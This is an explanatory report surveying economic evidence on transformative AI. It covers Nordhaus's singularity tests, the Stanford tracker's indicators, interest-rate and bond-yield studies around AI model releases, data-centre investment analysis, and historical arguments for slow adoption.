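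Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean that information technology and AI cross a boundary after which growth rises rapidly, as ever-faster improvements spread through the economy. The idea came mainly from computer scientists, who pointed to the cost of computation, which fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus observes that the standard discussion in computer science contains no explicit economic analysis. Falling computing costs won't cause such rapid growth if the economy still needs people for most of its work.

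### How growth could explode

The outcome depends on how easily capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, can replace labour. Nordhaus (2017), in the revised draft *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, calls the substitution of information for conventional inputs the key question. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 1.25 and labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital, firms will use about 1.25 percent more capital per worker.

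A standard formula shows why the number matters:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, measured by how much work it can do. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that output is 1 and capital receives half of all income. Capital then grows 100-fold while labour stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% |
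| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 17 | 72% |
| 2 | 30 | 91% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, output can at most double, however many machines firms add, because labour is a bottleneck. If the elasticity is above 1, capital can keep raising output without more workers, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent.

In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the workforce is constant, the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. A rough calculation explains why. With a constant workforce, output grows at capital's share of income, c, times the growth of effective capital. If the amount of capital grows as fast as output, at rate g, then

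g = c × (10% + g), so g = 10% × c/(1 − c)

Annual growth rises from 3.3 percent when capital's share is 25 percent to 10 percent at a share of 50 percent and 30 percent at a share of 75 percent. Faster growth pays for more capital, and as labour becomes less important, a smaller part of the economy holds growth back.

### Nordhaus's tests

From this theory Nordhaus derived tests and applied them to the American economy. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six of them:

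| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Price of capital | Becomes very low | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information's share of capital | Becomes dominant | Rising, but more than 100 years from dominance |
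| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as failures. Capital's share of income and information's share of capital moved in the right direction, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was close. Nordhaus concluded tentatively that a singularity is "not near", and said that the tests could give early warning. The forum post interprets "not near" as not before 2100, though another participant was unsure what probability Nordhaus would give to an earlier date.

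In the formula behind the wage test, workers gain from automation because they have more capital to work with, although people usually expect automation to hurt them. At an elasticity of 1.25, workers' share of income falls from 50 to 28 percent, but output becomes 17 times as large, so wages rise more than ninefold. This prediction weakens as machines become better substitutes for workers. If capital could replace labour perfectly, wages would not rise at all, however fast the economy grew. Slow wage growth is therefore poor evidence against a singularity, because the most complete form of automation would also produce it.

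Nordhaus's tests are structural, but he estimates dates by extrapolating trends. If capital receives 40 percent of income and gains half a point a year, its share will reach 100 percent in 120 years. If the yearly gain doubled every decade, this would take only about 36 years. Nordhaus's theory gives reasons to expect the yearly gain to change, because growth accelerates as capital's share rises, and faster growth adds capital more quickly. AI could also raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Nordhaus measured the trend when computers could replace people in far fewer tasks than they can now, so it is weak evidence about how fast capital's share would rise once AI could do most office work.

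Participants in the forum discussion also objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology affects the economy. One compared it with David Roodman's model, which fits a curve with random variation to the long history of economic growth and makes fewer assumptions about causes. Growth has accelerated over that history, so long-run data make an explosion look more likely than recent data do. Another participant replied that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist. Since growth had been relatively stagnant for about 40 years, this participant would add at least 20 to 40 years to a forecast like Roodman's.

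In 2021 Tom Davidson asked more broadly whether economic extrapolation can rule out transformative AI this century. His report for Open Philanthropy uses Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which is AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson concluded that economics doesn't rule out such AI, because it gives no strong reason to expect 3 percent growth until 2100. Nordhaus's results are better evidence that a growth explosion had not begun by the 2010s than that one will not begin before 2100.

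### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a regularly updated version of the tests, the Transformation Tracker, which it publishes in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The tracker looks for signs of transformative AI, with the added condition that the change be much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Its list of Nordhaus's six indicators includes the substitutability of capital for labour and the productivity growth that official statistics miss, where the forum summary has capital prices and wages.

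The lab kept three of the six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information's share of capital. It dropped substitutability because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity growth, which official statistics by definition don't contain, but plans to add it using its own project on the benefits of digital goods.

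The third indicator it dropped is the ratio of capital to output, because theory doesn't settle which way the ratio should move. In the example with an elasticity of 1.25, capital grew 100-fold and output 17-fold, so the ratio rose sixfold. But that example counts one machine as two if it can do twice the work. If firms get better machines instead of more of them, and statisticians count each one once, output can grow faster than capital and the ratio will fall. The lab expects that some kinds of capital might multiply before automation raises output much, and that output per unit of capital would grow later. Nordhaus's finding that the ratio was falling is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it first appears.

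The lab then added output growth, growth in output per hour worked, real interest rates and two measures of energy use. It included interest rates because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and because more productive capital should earn a higher return.

It also added the network-adjusted private capital share, which measures how much of the money spent on a product eventually goes to owners of capital, including through suppliers. Suppose a factory sells a machine for $100. It pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on capital and spends $50 on parts. If 60 percent of the money spent on parts eventually goes to owners of capital, they receive $60 in total, a share of 60 percent. At 100 percent, the whole supply chain would run without labour, and machines could make more machines without waiting for workers. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for the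 industry where it is highest, because this process could start in one industry while most of the economy still relied on people.

### How the lab classifies a reading

The lab classifies each indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of transformation. It first orients each series so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts a share s into its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 percent is as large as one from 50 to 68 percent.

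Next, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. Its model lets departures from the trend persist so that, for example, an economy in recession this quarter is more likely than usual to be weak in the next. The lab simulates many histories from the fitted model and refits the trend to each one to allow for uncertainty about the trend. It then simulates values for the years after 2019, centred on the trend's 2010 level, as if the trend had gone flat that year.

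The last step compares the average of the latest year of real data with one-year averages from the simulations. An average at or below the 20th percentile of the simulated averages counts as contradictory evidence, one from the 80th percentile to just below the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. Anything else is neutral.

The reading of 1 July 2026, which was still on the page on 24 August, had six neutral indicators, four mild, two strong and none contradictory:

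| Indicator | Reading | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
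| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its past range |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
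| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in these results. It does not specify how many strong readings would be decisive, so two people could disagree about whether the same future table showed that the transformation had begun.

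### Is six out of twelve unusual?

An indicator that behaves like the simulations has a 20 percent chance of reading mild or strong. Among 12 such indicators, chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 mild or strong readings, including 0.6 strong ones. If the indicators were independent, six or more would read mild or strong about 2 percent of the time, but the true figure is probably much higher.

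A single borderline indicator makes a large difference to the result. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, then called the Takeoff Tracker, showed real interest rates as neutral and only five indicators as mild or strong. The same calculation for five or more indicators gives 7 percent.

The indicators are also far from independent. Output growth goes into both productivity measures, and electricity generation uses much of the country's primary energy. Software and R&D capital is the numerator of one indicator and the denominator of another. If the 12 indicators formed six pairs whose members always moved together, at least half would read mild or strong about 10 percent of the time. With four groups of three, this would happen 18 percent of the time.

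Centring the simulations on 2010 causes a bigger problem, because it compares later values with 2010 levels rather than with a continuation of old trends. For example, an indicator might have risen by 0.02 a year since the 1990s, with a standard deviation of 0.15 around that trend. By 2019 it would typically be 0.18 above its 2010 level, at about the 88th percentile, and be rated mild. By 2026 it would be 0.32 above, at the 98th percentile, and be rated strong. Its old trend would be enough to produce both ratings, even if AI had no effect on it.

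The lab chose this design because it wants to count a persistent trend as evidence. This is reasonable if automation has been under way since the spread of computers, because in Nordhaus's theory capital's share should climb for decades before growth explodes. Centring on the extended trend would treat that climb as normal and might miss a gradual transformation. The design also makes it harder for an indicator that fell before 2019 to count as evidence, since it first has to make up that fall.

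However, this makes the tracker a poor test of whether modern AI has changed anything. Both strong indicators continue old upward trends. Among the other ten, four mild readings would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time, even if all ten were independent. A second set of readings, centred on the extended trend, would show whether an indicator had sped up since 2019.

The lab also added indicators in 2026, when it could already see how most of them had moved. It had theoretical reasons for each, so the problem is much less serious than choosing 13 keys from 200 questions. Still, readings from after the launch will be a cleaner test than earlier ones.

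### Rising for other reasons

Capital's share of income was already growing when Nordhaus first tested it, years before chatbots or coding agents. Economists have proposed several explanations unrelated to AI, including greater market power for large firms, competition from low-wage countries and weaker trade unions. AI could also cause further increases, but the total share is not enough to separate these causes.

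By Bayes' rule, such a reading should change a forecast only slightly. Suppose the chance of a strong reading for capital's share is 90 percent if a transformation has begun and 80 percent if it hasn't, because the old trend is likely to continue either way. A forecaster who had put the chance that a transformation has begun at 8 percent should then raise it only to about 9 percent after a strong reading. The lab warned in June that its indicators are consistent with explosive growth but "not necessarily proof" that it is coming.

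The mild readings have a similar weakness. Information-processing equipment has only returned to its early-2000s share of business equipment, and no growth explosion followed that earlier peak, around the end of the dot-com boom. New factories and electric cars can also raise demand for electricity, and government borrowing can raise interest rates. These readings would be more convincing if they rose together with productivity, but the productivity reading was neutral in July, and economists disagree about how to interpret the American productivity figures for 2025.

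### A late warning

Neutral readings for output and productivity don't show that a transformation is far away. In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, posted under the same title, one reader objects that AI would begin to improve itself rapidly only after crossing some threshold, so economic data from before that point could not hint at what was coming. The objection is largely right for output and productivity, but it goes too far for economic data as a whole, because developers would first have to build chips, data centres and power stations, all of which enter the statistics.

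Even a gradual acceleration would be hard to see until late. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubles every year. Suppose also that annual growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. A mild reading then requires growth about 1.7 points above normal, and a strong one about 3.3. If nothing else unusual happened, growth would behave as follows:

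| Year | Points added by AI | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.4 | Neutral |
| 2030 | 1.6 | Neutral |
| 2031 | 3.2 | Mild |
| 2032 | 6.4 | Strong |
| 2034 | 25.6 | Strong |

The indicator would still be neutral four years before growth reached the level in Cotra's definition, and would turn strong only two years before. If AI's contribution doubled every two years instead, the warnings would come twice as far ahead. The tracker's one-year averages add more delay, and the government publishes some of the capital data only once a year.

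*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates how large a change in growth would have to be to stand out in a single quarter. It fits a simple model to American growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculates the range that should contain 99 percent of future quarters. Annualized growth of 10 percent would be far outside that range, but 5 percent would be within it. The estimate uses only about 20 quarters, including part of the recovery from the pandemic, so the range may be too wide for normal times. Still, growth could exceed 5 percent in 2027, as an OpenAI employee has forecast, without showing that the economy had entered a new era.

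When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its indicators in June, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, said that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators" of AI's effects (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Output and productivity are probably lagging indicators, which change only after an event has begun. The wider project, *AI Economic Indicators*, also follows employment and the use of AI at work, which could change sooner.

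### Harder to mistake for hype

The lab nevertheless prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators", because a real transformation must eventually appear in the direct measures. An impressive demonstration can change opinions within a day, but the technology raises national productivity only if firms use it to produce more.

A 2001 essay by Ray Kurzweil shows the advantage of this approach. He argued from the accelerating pace of technology that the American economy could grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, which FAI treats as a forecast for 2002 onwards. Computers kept improving enormously, but between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. For two decades, better computers would have wrongly suggested that a growth explosion was imminent, while output and productivity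 figures correctly showed no sign of one.

Kurzweil replies that official statistics leave out most of the value of digital products, many of which are free. Using the minimum wage, he values the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at $287 billion, and he puts the annual benefit of all social media at more than $1 trillion. This method is generous because it assumes that an hour online is worth as much as an hour of paid work. Even so, $1 trillion was about 5 percent of American output. If this value had built up over 15 years, including it would have raised annual growth by about a third of a percentage point. It is therefore implausible that official statistics are missing growth of 20 percent a year, though they could be missing a modest improvement.

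The argument about hype is stronger for some of the 12 indicators than for others. If firms overestimate AI, they will still buy servers and software, build data centres and use more electricity. Investors who share their optimism may push up interest rates. All four mild indicators could therefore rise because people expect a transformation that never happens. Hype is less likely to raise output, although an investment boom can do so for a few years, and even less likely to raise productivity. But output and productivity are also likely to move last, so a forecaster has to choose between an early signal that hype could produce and a reliable one that may come too late to be useful.

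The network-adjusted capital share may be the best compromise. An industry that could expand with hardly any workers would show up in this measure before it was large enough to change national output. But high profits from a chip shortage would also raise the measure, without any more automation. Neither version of it is rising.

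## What interest rates and investment imply about AI

The price of a thirty-year bond could show a coming transformation sooner than output or productivity would, because it depends on what investors expect over the next thirty years. Some economists therefore look for signs of transformative AI in long-term interest rates, in how those rates move when developers release new AI models, and in how much AI firms spend on data centres.

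### Why both growth and extinction would raise rates

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from people's reasons for saving. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, or if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract their money, so either belief would raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) if enough people held it. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the information available to investors.

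The usual formula is

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ measures how strongly people prefer having something now to having it a year later.
- δ is the yearly probability of extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much.

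With ρ at 1 percent, δ at zero and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data never went above 5 percent.

Share prices would be harder to interpret. The risk of extinction should lower them. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

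The figure of 31 percent assumes that everyone is certain about the growth. Uncertainty makes a large difference, because a bond pays a fixed sum, which is worth little to people who have become very rich and nothing to people who are dead. Investors who think there is a 50 percent chance of explosive growth will value the bond almost entirely for the other 50 percent. Suppose that growth is 2 percent for 15 years and may then jump to 30 percent. With the same ρ and γ, the thirty-year real rate would be:

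| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A rate of 4 percent would thus be compatible with a one-in-four chance of explosive growth within 15 years, but not with near-certainty.

### Do rates follow growth?

The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tests whether higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. Earlier studies had to estimate expected inflation and subtract it from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They found similar results using professional inflation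 forecasts from 89 countries, which let them calculate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds existed.

The data points in the four-country comparison are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. The American series runs from 1999 to 2022, so it contains only two separate ten-year periods. The evidence also comes from growth of a few percent a year, but the formula has to hold for growth about ten times as fast. Still, the relationship has the sign the theory predicts. The paper also relates rates to changes in growth forecasts and to new patents, and those links are harder to dismiss as coincidence.

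The newest version dates from June 2026. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) reports that this version again finds that medium-term real rates rise with growth and expected growth, and recognises that uncertainty about the future can lower rates by making people save as a precaution. It also reports that the appendix lists models in which AI raises expected growth but not interest rates, including some in which people keep gaining access to new kinds of goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had made a related objection, that "economic growth" is not one thing. If a dollar in 2045 could buy a cure for dementia, people might save more for 2045 even if they expected to be rich.

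### Reading the level of rates

At the end of 2022 the American thirty-year real rate was 1.6 percent, according to *AGI and the EMH*. Chow and colleagues wrote that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or it would come much sooner than investors expected. They added that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of up to ten years.

The second explanation is more plausible for AI than for most subjects. Ordinarily, investors who know better than the market trade until the price is right. But someone who expects extinction can't enjoy the winnings from a bet that pays off afterwards, and someone who expects universal riches hardly needs them. They could borrow and spend more now, but a few thousand people doing so would barely affect the market for government bonds. Rates therefore reflect the beliefs of a very large number of savers, most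 of whom have probably never thought about AGI. (Investors who expect other people to change their minds soon can still profit, by betting that rates will rise.)

By March 2026 the thirty-year real rate had reached 2.75 percent. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. The Stanford tracker's mild reading for ten-year real rates reflects a similar rise. On the assumptions behind the table above, AI alone could explain a rise of that size if investors who had ignored explosive growth now gave it about a 30 percent chance. Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, though he thinks borrowing for data centres has probably added to it. He now claims only that rates show investors do not confidently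 expect growth near 30 percent in the next decade or two. Growth of 5 percent, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect this way.

### What bond yields do when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi try to isolate AI's effect on interest rates by looking at the days around major model releases. Their sample has 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model. If a release makes investors expect faster growth, the yield on long-term bonds, which is the return a buyer earns by holding them, should rise.

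Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted at least six weeks. Inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds behaved much like ordinary government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi were "very, very surprised", according to OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026). Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers often have early access.

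Bond yields move for many reasons, and 30 events is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi ran a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, matching the number of actual releases in each calendar year, and measured how yields moved around those dates. If random dates rarely produce a change as extreme as the one around actual releases, chance is a poor explanation for it.

The permutation test assumes that releases fall at random within a year, although one company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. A second test keeps the real spacing between releases and shifts the series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs so much data from after each release that Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out eight of the 30 dates.

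They also divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which suggests good news about the pace of progress, and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields.

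| Releases | Test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The good-news releases account for nearly all the effect. Over the three-week windows, yields also tended to fall more the further the Metaculus date moved forward, but that relationship disappears over six weeks.

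The result held up under several checks. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and they drew their random dates from central bank meetings and government bond auctions. Dropping any single release changed little, which matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. But dropping certain sets of two or three releases made the result statistically insignificant.

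There are two other reasons for caution. First, sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so a typical day that year fell inside three or four of the six-week windows. The regression can fully separate the overlapping effects only if every release has the same effect. Second, the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of these companies, showed no clear reaction to either group of releases. It would be odd for AI news to move government bonds but not Nvidia's shares, although the share price may already have reflected good news.

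### Why would good news lower yields?

In the formula, a lower real rate r means lower expected growth g or a lower yearly chance δ of an extreme outcome, which here includes a world of such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with γ at 2, the average release would have to cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, to explain the fall in r. Over 30 releases, these cuts add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. The second total is larger than the thirty-year real rate at the end of 2022. It is hard to believe that investors started with so much fear of AI and lost it as better models were released.

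The September 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), gave only these two explanations. Other economists have since suggested more, and the July 2026 version treats the question as open.

Caleb Maresca argues that transformative AI could lower interest rates, depending on who owns the assets that gain from it. Suppose that AI makes shareholders rich and reduces the value of other people's work. If the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds are mostly those whose work loses value, they will expect to be poorer and will want to save more, so yields will fall while the economy booms. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the risk-free rate drops almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation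 Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Both models assume transformative AI, but whether rates rise or fall depends on how its gains reach households.

Ricardo Caballero's version is more optimistic. The rich save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, demand for safe investments will rise even if nobody else becomes poorer. Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should fall. In a partial test, Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price, which is some evidence against the idea.

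A related study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which the developer keeps to itself, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This is consistent with the effect on yields depending on who receives the gains, because owners of closed models keep more of the profit.

None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI by 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. Most of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast later stayed above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

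### Falling on the news, rising over the years

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests whether news explains the rise in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put this rate about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates over three-day windows around AI releases, and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They attribute about a fifth of the rise to news about government deficits and none to central bank meetings, and call the rest a puzzle.

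The fall in yields around chatbot releases doesn't show that AI has kept rates down overall. Companies borrow for data centres over months, and this borrowing may not affect yields in the three days around a release. A 2026 column for Reuters argues that AI is a large part of the reason borrowing costs are higher, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. The column and the event studies could both be right if investment pushes rates up slowly while news pushes them down briefly. Christensen and Rudebusch also adopted Andrews and Farboodi's idea of using release dates, so their result is less of an independent confirmation than it may seem.

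### What the data centres would have to earn

Bond buyers may know little about AI. The managers of the largest technology companies know a good deal, and they are spending heavily on it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to make sense. They add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

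| Year | Capital spending, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

In their model, the amount of equipment a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. If AI makes the sector b times as productive, firms will want b times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The sector therefore began with 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 the five firms will have spent $2,452 billion. That has to cover one year of replacement for the old stock, the expansion, and three years of replacement for the larger stock:

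2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (b − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × b]

The solution is b ≈ 2.7. If these firms are not wasting money, their managers must therefore believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The answer depends heavily on 2027, which accounts for 44 percent of the spending. None of the five firms has issued formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated 2027 spending from contracts and leases. Applying the same method only to 2024–2026 gives a factor of about 2.0.

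Even a factor of 2.7 adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector started at about 3 percent of output. The much larger figures in the paper come from also assuming that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
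| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, citing the wide disagreement among AGI forecasts, so the investment data support only the first row. Wachter and Wachter call the last row "singularity", though it adds an average of 8.3 points to annual growth, far less than the 30 percent that Chow and colleagues have in mind.

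Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the method reveals what managers believe, and that managers can all be wrong at once. Telecommunications firms, for example, laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Competing companies may also overspend even when they judge the technology correctly, if each expects to win most of the market. Assuming each firm expects to be the only survivor still gives factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, but a bubble remains possible.

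### Why the three measures can disagree

In the Wachters' model, an investment boom can occur while bond markets stay calm. With a moderately cautious investor (a risk aversion of 3), the possibility of further booms raises the risk-free rate only from 3.6 percent to between 3.8 and 4.2 percent, depending on the scenario. Higher expected growth pushes the rate up, but the growth is so uncertain that people also want safe assets, which pushes it down. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could reduce the rise by another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

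How to interpret each measure depends on assumptions about who owns what. In the simple formula, one typical household represents everybody, so the people who buy bonds get rich along with the economy. The Wachters' investment calculation assumes that investors around the world will supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return. In Maresca's 2026 model, bondholders and shareholders fare differently, and yields can fall during a boom. Data on who buys bonds when a new AI model comes out, and on how much AI stock those buyers own, would help researchers choose between these accounts in a way that covering more releases would not.

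All three measures reflect what investors and managers believe, so they add no information about AI progress beyond what those people already have. Much of that information comes from the same demonstrations and model releases that structural forecasters try to discount. Long-term rates may reflect less of the excitement, because mistaken investors lose money, but yields that move within weeks of a release behave more like a short-term signal than a structural indicator.

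None of these studies has made a forecast about transformative AI that can be checked yet. The ten-year timelines that markets were rejecting in January 2023 run until 2033, and the Wachters' scenarios run until 2030. Anyone who bet in early 2023 that investors were wrong and that real rates would rise has made money so far. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years costs about 29 percent less at a real rate of 2.75 percent than at 1.6 percent. But that profit doesn't show that investors were wrong about AI, because rates fell around the AI news and rose at other times. The closest thing to a track record is the link between past real rates and later growth in Chow's four countries. Those outcomes are known, but growth never came close to 30 percent.

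## Structural forecasts of slow adoption and economic effects

Steam power, electricity and computers each raised productivity long after they appeared, because firms had to reorganise before they gained much from them. If AI follows the same course, the release of a better model this month should hardly change a forecast of productivity in 2030. Discounting short-term signals is therefore easier to justify when forecasting productivity than when forecasting AGI. Some forecasters have given specific numbers that others can check.

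### Why the gains come late

The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Engineers had to place the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, regardless of the order of the work. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work.

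Making full use of electric motors usually meant constructing a new factory building, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Computers followed a similar course, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers, which had used computers to reorganise their deliveries and stock.

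Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why official statistics exaggerate the delay. A firm that retrains its staff or redesigns its work is investing, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The next year all 100 are back at their old jobs and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 percent, although the redesign improved it by only 15 percent. On a chart, this dip and climb form the J in the paper's title.

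For the United States, this correction raises total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. In a 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. Corrected productivity therefore grew about 4 percent more than official productivity over those 13 years, so official figures understated annual growth by only about 0.3 percentage points. An error of that size could hide a modest effect of AI, but not explosive growth.

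The J-curve is hard to use as a forecast because the theory doesn't specify how long the dip in productivity lasts. Economists should expect weak productivity before a boom, but a disappointing technology would also produce it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made this point in February 2026 when he wrote "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI" and then "Maybe not" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

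### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI, which they treat as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They divide its progress into the invention of methods, the development of products, early adoption by users, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws.

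Each stage has its own speed limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of law. An AI that passes the bar exam may be of limited use to lawyers, because their work is different from answering exam questions. Once a good product exists, people have to learn to use it, and firms have to change how they work. Narayanan also thinks that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn from practical use, so slow adoption would slow invention as well. He expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

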